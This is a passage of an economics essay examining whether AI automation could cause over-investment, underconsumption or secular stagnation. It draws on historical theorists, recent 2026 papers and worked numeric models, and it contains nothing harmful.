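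The results for the other countries are inconclusive because capital income was higher than investment in some years and lower in others. South Korea may also be a poor example, as it was still catching up with richer countries. Geerolf acknowledges that investment can have benefits that its owners don't collect, in which case cutting it could do harm. In *Assessing Aggregate Tests of Efficiency for Dynamic Economies*, Barbie, Hagedorn and Kaul criticise the original test for assuming too much about the future, but their own test also indicates that the United States does not over-accumulate capital. In *Dynamic efficiency in world economy*, Luo, Kinugasa and Kajitani applied the 1989 test to a larger set of data and found that efficiency in major economies fell for a period and then rose.

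On this evidence, a market economy with ordinary human managers can probably invest too much, but nobody has found a rich country anywhere near the 90% row of the golden-rule table. The test would be less useful for an AI-run economy, because it can detect saving that makes everybody worse off but not an owner who will never spend. The automated economy that saves 90% passes every year, because capital earns all 100 units of output and firms invest 90. Tugan-Baranovsky's closed loop of coal and iron falls exactly on the line between passing and failing, since its firms invest everything they earn.

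### Soviet targets and Chinese consumers

The Soviet Union is the best-known case of a state that put production ahead of consumers. In an 1899 passage that Luxemburg quotes, Lenin argued that industries making producer goods were bound to grow faster than those making consumer goods. Soviet planners later turned this claim into a policy of prioritizing steel, coal and machinery. In 1928 Grigory Feldman, an economist at the state planning agency, gave them a model much like the automated economy above. In his model, using more machines to make machines lowers consumption at first and raises it later.

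Soviet consumption rose for decades after the Second World War, so the investment was not all wasted. But factories had to meet output targets, often set in tonnes, and rarely closed when customers disliked their products. Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because the plan measured their output by weight.

Soviet growth also slowed as the investment share rose. The economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer concluded in the 1990s that the Soviet economy had been unusually bad at substituting capital for labour, so each new machine added less output than the last. The golden-rule table shows the same pattern. Capable AI might change it, because machines would no longer need scarce workers to run them. But AI would not by itself fix the planners' targets, and if a planner rewarded factories for the tonnes of chandeliers they made, automated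 factories would make more tonnes of chandeliers.

China is harder to classify. For most of the past two decades, its households have consumed only about 35 to 40% of GDP, and investment has taken 40% or more. In the United States, households consume about two-thirds. But China's economy grew so fast that consumption per person still rose several-fold over the same period, so the low share alone doesn't make China a clear case of production at consumers' expense. For much of that time, China looked like the high savers in the automated economy, who get a small share of something that grows quickly.

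Some of China's capital investment was useful, such as power grids and busy railway lines, but some was not, including many flats left empty or unfinished by the property slump that began in 2021. Chinese families save a lot partly because public pensions and health insurance are thin, and local officials long had a better chance of promotion if their area grew fast. Neither incentive has much to do with what people would like to consume. Economists still disagree about how much of the investment will pay off, and a low consumption share isn't enough to tell.

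### Evidence from the AI build-out

The current boom in AI investment is large by historical standards but small compared with these cases. Jason Furman, an economist and former White House adviser, estimates that US spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment has reached about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the economy without the boom. Spending above its earlier trend came to 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but he finds that it raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies imported most of the equipment. The effect is about 0.6% when the simulation includes the rise in share prices, which encourages shareholders to spend.

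So far, the boom has changed the mix of American investment more than the total. According to Furman, private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on factory construction, adjusted for costs, fell 22% in a year. Even with AI-related investment included, private investment is less than 19% of GDP, far below the 77% in the opening example of a runaway economy.

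Furman's simulation can show how building data centres affects spending and jobs. It leaves out any productivity gains, so it can't show whether the data centres will be worth having. Furman stresses that it relies on a single model. It also assumes that imports make up 75% of the extra spending on construction and equipment combined.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compared 24 mostly rich countries using an index of how ready each was for AI in 2023 (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, *Online annex*). In countries with higher scores, household consumption tended to fall as a share of GDP over the next two years, even after allowing for its initial level. We would expect this if AI were shifting output from consumption to investment.

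This is weak evidence that consumers are losing out. The index combines digital infrastructure, education, innovation and regulation, so it doesn't measure AI investment, and countries that score well on it differ in many other ways. Consumption can also rise while its share of GDP falls. If consumption grows from 60 to 63 while GDP grows from 100 to 108, the share drops from 60% to about 58%, though people are buying 5% more. The main bulletin, *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), reports that higher share prices have supported consumption, notably in the United States.

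For Luxemburg's question, the use of the data centres matters more than their cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), divides the data centres' work into research, training new models and running finished models for users. Research and training are the nearest thing to machines making machines, since they use computers to produce better AI. Running models serves customers now. Carollo and colleagues found that use was growing fast among both consumers and firms, although most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and that the effect on productivity still appeared small. They attribute the building boom to both present demand and expected future demand, so some of the investment depends on demand that may not appear.

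The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about twice that. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. They estimate that the productivity boom needed to justify the spending would add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030. The width of that range reflects how little anyone knows. The calculation also assumes that the firms are right to invest this much, so it can't be evidence that they are.

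More of the money now comes from lenders. Aldasoro and colleagues report that AI firms raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023, and they warn of overinvestment if hopes for AI prove too high. An owner with enough money can wait indefinitely for customers, but a firm with bonds to repay needs cash on fixed dates. If sales disappoint, it will have trouble borrowing for the next data centre. Furman estimates that an end to the boom and the loss of the gains in AI shares would together cut US growth by about half a percentage point in the following year and a quarter of a point the year after.

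## Underconsumption: when displaced workers stop buying

Tugan-Baranovsky was arguing against a more common fear, which economists call underconsumption, that an economy can make more than its people have the money to buy. This happens when the people who want more goods can't afford them and the people with income to spare don't want more. Firms can't sell all they could make at prices that cover their costs, so they cut production and lay off workers, who then buy less. Automation could cause this if it moved income from wages to owners who spend little of it.

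### Say's law and its early critics

The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say denied that an economy could produce too much of everything. In his *Treatise on Political Economy* (1803), he argued that people sell goods in order to buy other goods, and that money only changes hands in between. A farmer who sells wheat for 10 has 10 to spend on cloth. If hats pile up unsold, hatters have made too many hats, and other producers have made too little to offer in exchange for them. Later economists called this Say's law. In modern terms, it runs:

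- Producing and selling goods creates income equal to the value of the goods.
- People spend all of that income, because whatever they don't consume they save, and savings pay for investment.
- Total spending is therefore always enough to buy whatever the economy produces.

The Swiss economist Simonde de Sismondi attacked this reasoning in *New Principles of Political Economy* (1819). A manufacturer who replaces workers with machines saves their wages, but those wages had been buying other manufacturers' goods. The rich don't make up for the lost sales, since one rich family wears far fewer coats than a thousand poor ones. Sismondi mocked economists who cared only about a nation's net income. By their logic, he wrote, the ideal would be for the king of England to live alone on the island and turn a crank while automata did all the country's work.

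In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1820), Thomas Malthus argued that landlords and capitalists can afford to buy more but may choose to save instead. If they cut their own consumption and invest the savings in production, more goods reach the market while the people who could afford them are buying less. Malthus therefore thought an economy needed people who consumed without making goods for sale, such as landlords and their servants.

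Malthus's friend David Ricardo replied that saving is a form of spending. A capitalist who saves money uses it to hire workers and buy materials, and the workers spend their wages. Ricardo thought producers could misjudge which goods people wanted, but he didn't think people would run out of wants. In 1821, however, he added a chapter to his own *Principles* conceding that machines could hurt workers as a class. He wrote in a letter that year that if machines did all the work, only people who could buy or hire a machine would be able to consume anything. He expected the owners to keep buying, so in his view automation could ruin workers without leaving any goods unsold.

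In *The Physiology of Industry* (1889), the English economist J. A. Hobson and the businessman A. F. Mummery revived the case against saving. They argued that the well-off save too much and that their savings fund more mills than consumer demand can keep busy. Hobson later blamed imperialism on the same surplus, which investors sent abroad in search of profit. He wanted higher wages and taxes on unearned income to absorb it at home.

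### The step that Keynes denied

John Maynard Keynes praised Hobson in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) but thought he had misidentified the problem. Hobson argued that people invested surplus savings in unprofitable mills, while Keynes was more concerned about savings that people never invested.

Keynes accepted that production creates an equal amount of income, but he denied that people necessarily spend all of it, because a decision to save is not a decision to invest. Someone who skips dinner today to save money doesn't order a dinner for next year, so their saving gives restaurants no reason to build bigger kitchens.

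Suppose an economy can produce 100, and households spend 80% of their income and save the rest. At full output they save 20. If firms want to invest only 10, total spending is 90 and a tenth of the output goes unsold. Firms cut production, incomes fall and households save less. The decline stops at an output of 50, where households save 10 and firms invest 10. Ricardo would have said the 20 saved at full output was already paying for workers and machines. Other economists expected interest rates to fall until firms wanted to borrow all of it, but Keynes doubted this would always happen.

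Keynes thus turned underconsumption into a problem of total spending. A slump requires both weak consumption and weak investment. Low wages alone don't cause one, because investment can take the place of consumption, as it does in Tugan-Baranovsky's thought experiment.

### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models whether firms would hold back on layoffs if those layoffs destroyed demand. In the model, several identical firms sell the same product, and each decides how many of its tasks to hand over to AI. A firm that automates keeps the whole saving on wages. The workers it lays off buy less from every firm in the sector, so it bears only part of the lost sales.

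Suppose the wage for a task is 1 and AI does it for 0.3, which saves 0.7. Workers spend half their wages in the sector, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of the income they lose. Each automated task then costs the sector:

lost sales = 0.5 × 70% × 1 = 0.35

Automation also gets harder as it spreads. With what the model calls a friction of 1, the first tasks cost almost nothing to convert, and a task at the 60% mark costs 0.6. A firm that looks only at its own profit stops where the saving no longer covers its own lost sales and the conversion cost:

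competing firms' rate = (saving − lost sales ÷ number of firms) ÷ friction

Firms that maximised their joint profit would count all the lost sales:

cooperative rate = (saving − lost sales) ÷ friction

The table works out the results, with profit and income averaged over all tasks, automated or not.

| | Tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
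| Firms cooperate | 35% | +0.06 | 0.76 |
| Five firms compete | 63% | +0.02 | 0.56 |
| Very many firms compete | 70% | 0 | 0.51 |

With five firms, each task a firm automates reduces its own sales by 0.07 and its rivals' sales by 0.28. With very many firms, competition eliminates the entire gain in profit, while workers lose about half their income. A monopolist would stop automating at 35% of tasks, because it would bear all the lost sales itself.

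Firms that foresaw the lost sales would still automate, because automating 63% of tasks is the best choice for each of the five firms whatever the others do. The outcome can also be worse than no automation. If AI cost 0.8 and conversion were free, each automated task would save a firm 0.2 but reduce the sector's sales by 0.35. Even two competing firms would automate everything, and each would end up 0.15 per task poorer. In *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, Ganz (2026) connects this to Marx's idea that competition forces firms to do things that undermine the system they all depend on.

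### Where the lost sales go

In the basic model, the price falls until everything sells. A task yields one unit of the product whether a person or an AI does it, so the sector makes as much at 70% automation as at zero.

Somebody else must therefore be getting the goods that laid-off workers no longer buy. Suppose people outside the sector spend 1 for every unit it produces. Before automation, workers spend another 0.5, so the price is 1.50 and workers get a third of the goods. With 70% automated, workers spend about 0.26, the price falls to about 1.26, and their share of the goods drops to a fifth. People outside the sector get the rest for the same money as before. This is bad for the workers, but it is closer to Ricardo's fear than to Sismondi's.

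Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the harm as a deadweight loss, meaning a loss that nobody else gains. Their calculation counts profits and workers' money income but not what other buyers gain from lower prices. In an extension where AI produces more per task than a person, they concede that measuring in money understates the gain in real consumption. Some of the waste is still real. With very many firms, the last task automated costs 0.3 for the AI and 0.7 to convert, which together equal the displaced worker's wage, so automating it saves nothing and the worker may be left with nothing to do. But the cooperative rate of automation is a doubtful ideal, because it is the rate a cartel would choose, and in the example it would keep the price at about 1.38.

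The basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing in the sector. If the owners of the five firms spent half their profits there, automation would fall from 63% to 58%, still far above 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one sector understates the danger, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in the others. Lost wages do reduce those sales, but owners may also spend or invest their profits in other industries, which the model does not include.

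Their proposed test is whether profits fall while firms lay off large numbers of workers. Cost-cutting technology would normally raise profits, at least for a time. They acknowledge that job losses are not yet large enough for the test, and they describe their result as a weakness in the economy rather than a crisis already under way.

### Which policies would change the outcome

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge each policy by whether it lowers automation to the rate that maximises the firms' joint profit. These are the rates for the five competing firms.

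| Policy | Rate firms choose | Rate with the highest joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 35% |
| Tax of 0.28 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 63% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 63% | 35% |
| Firms pay all their profits to workers | 58% | 35% |
| Retraining replaces 65% of lost income, not 30% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Three of the five firms agree to hold back | 49% for those three | 35% |

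The automation tax works because it charges a firm for exactly the sales its rivals lose when it automates. A basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates, so it gives no reason to automate less. A profits tax takes the same fraction of whatever a firm earns, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Profit-sharing helps only a little, because workers spend only half of what they receive in the sector. Retraining reduces the harm from each layoff, which justifies more automation and halves the gap. An agreement among firms would tend to collapse, because each member could earn more by breaking it.

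In their March 2026 abstract, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that only an automation tax could correct the problem. The abstract Ganz quoted in August drops the word "only" but still lists the other policies as unable to eliminate the excess.

The test is also narrow. A basic income fails it completely, but in the basic model the sector produces the same amount at every rate of automation, so giving workers money would get them a larger share of the goods. If the aim is to give people what they want rather than raise firms' profits, a basic income may do more good than the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that a basic income would raise living standards and recommend it alongside the tax.

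### Owners who have enough

Output itself falls only if the people who receive the income don't spend it. The economist Alex Imas examines this case in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, starting with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and no more. Once machines do all the fishing and picking, the workers earn nothing. The machines could supply 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

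Imas then builds a model in which firms produce only what people will buy:

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average propensity to consume)

Baseline consumption is spending that doesn't depend on income. The propensity to consume is the fraction of each extra unit of income that people spend. Here it is an average for workers and owners, weighted by each group's share of income. In his example, workers spend 90% of extra income and owners spend 20%.

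| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 5% |
| Average propensity to consume | 62% | 23.5% |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | 52 |

Baseline consumption would have to double to about 77 to keep output at 100. It rises much less, even though prices fall by 30%, because Imas assumes that people soon have enough. He gives the example of lighting, which became about 40,000 times cheaper between 1800 and the 1990s without people wanting 40,000 times as much light. But people who had enough light spent the money they saved on air conditioning and foreign travel, and he expects AI to create new things to want as well.

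This version of the model has no investment, so whatever owners save leaves the economy. When Imas adds investment, it has to rise from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output at 100. He considers that unrealistic unless profitable projects become much more common. If interest rates can't fall far enough to encourage the extra investment, output drops to about 37.

The owners Imas describes save 80% of each extra unit of income, which makes them almost as thrifty as the people in the automated economy that saves 90% of its output. But they don't build new machines, because they see no customers for what the machines would make.

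Imas himself thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy, and he calls the conditions for that "too extreme". Nearly all human work would have to disappear, the owners would have to run out of things they want to buy or invest in, and governments would have to do nothing. He expects weak demand to slow growth rather than reverse it. He also warns against using GDP to measure the harm, because millions of people could lose their main source of income while output kept rising.

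In another model he describes, *Robots Are Us* by Seth Benzell and colleagues, displaced workers matter as savers rather than as customers. Young people save for retirement out of their wages, and those savings pay for the economy's machines. When durable software pushes wages down, saving falls too. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then sinks to 4.2% below its starting point, with 65% less capital. With a much higher saving rate, people end up permanently better off. The remedy in this model is therefore to give money to people who will save it, rather than to people who will spend it, as in the other model. Imas's answer to both is a public investment fund that pays every citizen a dividend from a stake they cannot sell.

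### The "ghost GDP" dispute

The idea of underconsumption reached stock market investors in February 2026 with Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The investment research firm wrote it as an imaginary memo from June 2028 and presented it as a scenario, not a prediction. In it, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies under pressure buy more AI. The memo's term for the result is "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy".

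The economist Brian Albrecht replied in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) that there is no such output, because every dollar of GDP is a dollar of somebody's income. In the scenario, labour's share of income falls from 56% to 46%, and the difference goes to owners, who spend some of it on consumption and save the rest. Albrecht also pointed out that technology companies in the memo spend heavily on data centres while demand supposedly collapses. The trading firm Citadel Securities made the same point in its reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), arguing that because GDP equals total spending, it can rise only if some kind of spending rises too.

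This argument rules out ghost GDP but not a slump, because the identity also holds when output and spending fall together, as they do in Keynes's example. Albrecht says that owners' savings finance investment, but Keynes denied that step. Gerard MacDonell, an analyst quoted by Finviz, invoked Say's law but said only that the people who receive the income are "likely" to spend it, which is a weaker claim than Say's. Citadel Securities was more careful. It said that a lasting contraction would require labour income to fall with no compensating rise in investment, government transfers or foreign demand, and judged that combination improbable.

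### How much labour income could fall

In the United States, any loss of spending would depend on how much workers' total pay fell, which can differ from the fall in their share of income. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) estimates both for 2030. Its three scenarios differ in how much work AI can do, how widely firms use it and how easily displaced workers find new jobs. "Cognitive workers" here means managers, professionals, and sales and office staff.

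| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Cognitive workers' total pay, compared with no AI | −0.3% | −4.6% | −31.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even in the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn slightly more than they would have without AI, because their share of the economy falls from 60% to 45% but the economy is much larger. Cognitive workers lose nearly a third of their pay, but builders, electricians and others gain almost the same amount because AI makes their work relatively scarce. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up the cognitive workers' loss.

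These are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. Their model assumes that AI does not take over physical work before 2030. It also leaves out the feedback in which laid-off workers spend less, which causes more layoffs. It can therefore indicate how large the first loss of income might be, but not whether a slump would follow.

Imas's propensities to consume allow a rough estimate of how much of the extra output consumers would buy. If GDP without AI is 100, labour income in the extreme scenario rises by about 0.3 and owners' income by about 32. If workers spend 90% of their gain and owners 20% of theirs, consumption rises by about 7, which is only a fifth of the extra output. The other 25 or so would need to go into investment, government services or exports, or firms would not produce it.

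Labour income does fall in a scenario with less impressive AI, which Korinek and colleagues describe in a footnote. In it, AI replaces workers without making the work much more productive, no new tasks appear for people, and firms are slow to add capital. GDP ends up 7.2% higher than it would have been without AI, but labour income falls by 4.3% of that no-AI GDP. With the same propensities to consume, consumption would drop by about 1.6% of no-AI GDP, and other spending would have to rise by nearly 9% of it for the economy to reach that output.

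## Secular stagnation and the interest rate in an automated economy

Investment could fill a gap in spending if borrowing became cheap enough. When interest rates fall, firms find more projects worth funding and households have less reason to save. The natural rate of interest is the inflation-adjusted rate at which total spending matches what the economy can produce. If a central bank can bring interest rates to that level, weak consumption changes what the economy makes but need not cause unemployment.

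Sometimes the natural rate is too low to reach. People can always hold cash, which pays nothing, so a central bank can't push its own rate much below zero. With inflation at 2%, the lowest inflation-adjusted rate it can reach is about −2%. Secular stagnation is a condition in which people persistently want to save more than firms want to invest at any interest rate the central bank can reach. ("Secular" here means lasting for an age.)

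A recession usually ends within a year or two, often with the help of lower interest rates, but secular stagnation lasts unless the government steps in. O'Rourke, in a British Academy lecture, describes the idea as at least as much a policy prescription as a prediction. The American economist Robert Gordon, who expects slow productivity growth to last for decades, separates it from secular stagnation in *Distinguishing between secular stagnation and slow long-term growth*. Where productivity grows slowly, everyone may have a job but living standards barely improve. Secular stagnation leaves idle people and machines that could be producing more. An AI-run economy could therefore have rapid technical progress and secular stagnation at the same time.

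### Hansen's forecast and the post-war boom

The idea of secular stagnation comes from the American economist Alvin Hansen, who was trying to explain the Great Depression. US output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933 (Andolfatto 2016, *Alvin Hansen's Secular Stagnation*). It then grew strongly for four years before falling again. Eslake (2014) links the second fall to the government withdrawing its stimulus, but Hansen suspected a longer-lasting cause.

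In *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth*, a speech given in December 1938, Hansen (1939) started, like Keynes, from the need for investment to fill the gap between what people consume and what the economy can produce. In the nineteenth century, growing populations needed houses, settlers needed railways, and inventors created new industries. Hansen estimated that population growth accounted for about 60% of American investment in the second half of the century. But the US population, which had grown by 16 million in the 1920s, was growing half as fast in the 1930s, and there was little new land to settle, which left mainly technology to drive investment. He doubted that cheap loans alone would persuade firms to build.

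Hansen called for faster technical progress, because industries such as railways and cars had absorbed enormous investment. But they did so only while they were growing. Railway builders laid track at about the same pace from the 1870s to the 1890s, and Hansen thought this was not enough to keep the economy expanding. By the same reasoning, a data-centre boom that levelled off would stop contributing to growth in demand even if firms kept building.

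Hansen's forecast soon looked wrong. The US population grew by about 19 million in the 1940s and 28 million in the 1950s, and the post-war economy boomed. George Terborgh had argued in a 1945 book that population growth was a poor guide to spurts of economic growth, according to Marginal Revolution's *George Terborgh's The Bogey of Economic Maturity* (2014). But the boom is a weak test of Hansen's theory, because he had warned about a country with few births and a cautious government, and the United States instead had a baby boom and a much larger federal budget.

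### Summers and the objections

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the term "secular stagnation" in a talk at an International Monetary Fund conference in 2013. Conversable Economist's *Secular Stagnation* (2013) connects the talk to Hansen's speech. The Federal Reserve had held its rate near zero for almost five years, yet the recovery was slow. Summers added that even the housing bubble before the 2008 crisis had not overheated the economy. He suggested that the natural rate might have fallen to −2% or −3%.

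Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, doubted that the natural rate could stay negative for long. He wrote in 2015 that if people could borrow at negative real rates forever, it would be profitable to level the Rocky Mountains to save fuel for trains and cars. He also noted that a country with too much saving can invest it abroad. Neither argument is decisive, because firms may not trust rates to stay low for the life of a project, and investing abroad doesn't help if the whole world is saving too much. But by 2019 US unemployment had fallen to about 3.5% with the Federal Reserve's rate around 2%, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent shortage of demand.

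The rise in interest rates after 2021 was a bigger challenge to the idea of secular stagnation. Inflation surged, the Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero to above 5%, and the economy kept growing. The Bank for International Settlements reports in its *Annual Economic Report 2026* that bond yields now exceed economic growth in many countries, after years well below it.

Interest rates can be high even when the natural rate is low, because central banks raise rates above it to fight inflation. The BIS also attributes part of the recent rise in long-term yields to worries about government finances. In *Are Financial Markets Good Predictors of R‑Star?*, Cho and Williams (2025) found that bond prices add no information about future real rates beyond what economic models provide, and concluded that the era of low natural rates was probably not over. In 2026 they put the US natural rate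 at about 1%, down from 2.5 to 4% between 1970 and 2000. The central bank can still lower rates to that level, so the United States is not in secular stagnation now. Heavy government borrowing may be part of the reason, which would fit Hansen's theory.

### How a lower labour share raises saving

Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi connect low interest rates with inequality. They assume that people enjoy holding wealth as well as spending it, and they treat wealth as a luxury, so the rich save a larger share of their income. Suppose workers save 5% of their income, owners save 40%, and total income is 100.

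| | Labour share 60% | Labour share 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' saving | 3 | 2 |
| Owners' saving | 16 | 24 |
| Total desired saving | 19 | 26 |

Desired saving rises from 19% to 26% of income although nobody has become thriftier. The labour share falls further here than in the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, where it stops at about 45%.

Suppose that firms want to invest 19 when the real interest rate is 2%, and 1 more for every percentage point the rate falls. The rate would have to fall to −5% for them to invest 26. If the central bank can't cut the rate below −2%, firms invest 23. Output then drops to about 88, the level at which people want to save 23.

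Workers could put off the problem by borrowing 7 a year from the owners and spending it. After ten years they would owe 70, and at 2% interest they would pay the owners 1.4 a year. Workers would have spent nearly all of that 1.4, but owners would save much of it, so demand would weaken further. Mian, Straub and Sufi call this "indebted demand". They argue that rich Americans' extra saving since the 1980s has largely financed borrowing by other households and the government, with little increase in investment.

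The US labour share and the natural rate of interest have fallen together. *The R∗–Labor Share Nexus* (2026), a post by Cho and Williams on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that the labour share fell from 60–65% before 2000 to about 55%. A natural rate one percentage point lower is associated with a labour share about 2.5 points lower. Cho and Williams warn that this correlation doesn't establish a cause. Slower productivity growth and longer lives could have reduced both, so the data are consistent with the inequality argument but don't confirm it.

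### What investment would have to do

Investment has to rise by more than a third and stay at that level to absorb the extra saving in the example. Hansen distinguished two ways this can happen. Capital can widen, meaning that it grows in step with output, or deepen, meaning that the economy uses more capital for each unit of output.

Suppose the capital stock is three times a year's output and 5% of it wears out annually, so replacing it takes 15 of every 100 units produced. Saving 19 units leaves 4 for new capital, and the stock grows by 1.3% a year. Saving 26 leaves 11, and it grows by 3.7%. If saving were 26 and AI raised output growth to 3.7% as well, capital would grow in step with output and its return need not fall. If output kept growing at 1.3%, capital would rise to about 4.1 times output, and each new machine would probably earn less than the one before.

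Liberty Street Economics (2026) says the critical question for AI's effect on the natural rate of interest is whether AI raises productivity once or raises growth lastingly. After a single jump in productivity, firms need a burst of new equipment and then mostly replacements. If growth stays higher, they need more equipment every year, so a lasting increase in growth would absorb more saving.

Some models leave out the possibility of a shortage of demand. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), new kinds of work for people can hold the labour share at about 60% instead of 40%, but long-run output is then somewhat lower because workers save less and the economy builds less capital. In this model, more saving leads to more machines, a link that Keynes denied. Caballero's *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026) gives a reason the link might hold for AI. AI equipment can do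 workers' jobs, so its return falls more slowly as firms add to it, while owners who grow richer save more and accept lower returns. Investment and wealth can then increase each other, but only while investors' beliefs stay aligned.

### The BIS demand bottleneck

Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, asks whether a shrinking consumer market could stop automation. The BIS report describes a model in which AI can take over a growing share of production tasks. Households are either workers or owners of capital, and owners spend less of each extra unit of income than workers do. Firms pay to automate another task only if they expect future sales to justify the cost.

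The model produces four scenarios, depending on how much AI can automate and how far the rewards for innovation come from consumers.

| Scenario | Output growth | Labour share | Natural rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Higher than in a demand bottleneck | Unchanged |
| Bounded productivity boost | Permanently higher by a fixed margin | Higher than in a demand bottleneck | Rises |
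| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Falls, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then falls below its old level |

A hypothetical firm illustrates the bottleneck. Automating a task costs the firm 10 and wins it sales equal to 1% of all consumer spending for five years. Half of those sales are profit. If consumers spend 500 a year, the firm earns 12.5 and goes ahead. But suppose earlier automation has raised total output from 700 to 800 while cutting consumer spending from 500 to 380, because more income goes into AI equipment. The same project would then earn 9.5, which is less than it costs, so the firm abandons it.

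Growth rises at first because each newly automated task makes the economy more productive. But each one also moves income away from workers and shrinks the market for the next, until automation stalls. Growth then drops below its old trend because innovators are selling to a weaker consumer market than before AI. Interest rates also fall, but in this scenario that doesn't revive growth.

The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the firm's profits lasted six years instead of five, it would earn 11.4 in the smaller market and still automate. The BIS acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much AI profits depend on consumers, how fast competition will erode them or how quickly AI products will become obsolete. The model shows that a bottleneck is possible, but this result rests on the assumption that innovators rely heavily on consumer spending. Companies that sold mainly to other companies,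 or to a few rich owners, might never face one. Today's interest rates don't indicate whether a bottleneck is coming either, because the natural rate rises at first in the demand bottleneck and in both faster-growth scenarios.

### When a central bank can turn a slump into a boom

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) study a more immediate danger, that automation could cause unemployment by weakening demand. In their model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Owners begin with 40% of income, and AI raises their share to 43%. AI would also raise potential output (what the economy could produce with everyone employed) by 10% once firms had built the new equipment.

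Suppose output starts at 100 and the central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed. Workers' spending always equals their wages, so owners' spending on consumption and investment has to equal the rest of output:

output = owners' spending ÷ owners' share of income = 40 ÷ 0.43 = 93

Owners still spend 40, because 43% of 93 is the same income as before. Workers' income falls from 60 to 53. As in *The AI Layoff Trap*, each firm's automation reduces other firms' sales, and output falls by 7% when it could have risen by 10%. With a labour share of 45%, output would be 73 by the same formula, though a central bank would be unlikely to keep its rate unchanged during such a collapse.

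If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the slump becomes a boom led by investment. Workers' consumption drops at first because their share of income falls before most of the new equipment is in place. In the long run, they get 57% of a total income of 110, or about 63, slightly more than they had before AI.

Keeping everyone employed requires real wages to fall at first. Employers rarely cut pay, so real wages fall through rising prices, and the central bank has to tolerate the inflation. Later, once the investment boom fades, the natural interest rate falls below its starting level. In a version of the model where safe bonds pay only 0.5% at the outset, the central bank's rate reaches zero and output stays below potential.

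Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies funded by a tax on owners. A subsidy reduces inflation by making workers cheaper to hire, and supports spending by raising their income. In a slump it encourages investment by giving firms more customers, but at full employment it leaves fewer resources for investment.

They stress that they are not predicting a slump, and that their figures only illustrate the mechanism. AI that sped up scientific discovery could raise investment enough to prevent one. The problem they describe is also easier to fix than the one in the BIS model. A central bank can cut rates to replace missing consumption with investment, as long as it has room to cut, whereas firms in the demand bottleneck lose their reason to innovate even as rates fall.

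### Spending that could replace mass consumption

If these theories are right, production that no longer met most people's wants would eventually shrink for lack of buyers, unless something other than mass consumption sustained demand. Owners could consume far more than they do now, or governments could spend more, as Hansen proposed, though they could spend the money on weapons as easily as on parks.

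Competition between firms can also sustain investment for a time. The BIS suggests that the largest cloud-computing companies may be spending so heavily on AI partly because they believe only a few firms will dominate the market. In its analysis of such contests, more spending reduces the sector's total gain and can turn it into a loss. The canal, railway and dotcom booms all attracted more capital than sales could justify, and each ended in a recession. Such competition can delay the need for customers, but only as long as lenders and shareholders keep funding it.

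A central bank could unintentionally help shift production away from what consumers want. At a real interest rate of −5%, a firm can profitably build a factory that costs 100 and returns 96 a year later. Building it creates jobs, but the factory never earns back its cost. If rates had to stay that low for investment to absorb owners' saving, the economy could avoid stagnation by over-accumulating capital. Subsidies that raised workers' pay would fill the same gap in demand with spending on things workers chose to buy.

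## Keynes's fifteen-hour week and the record of hours worked

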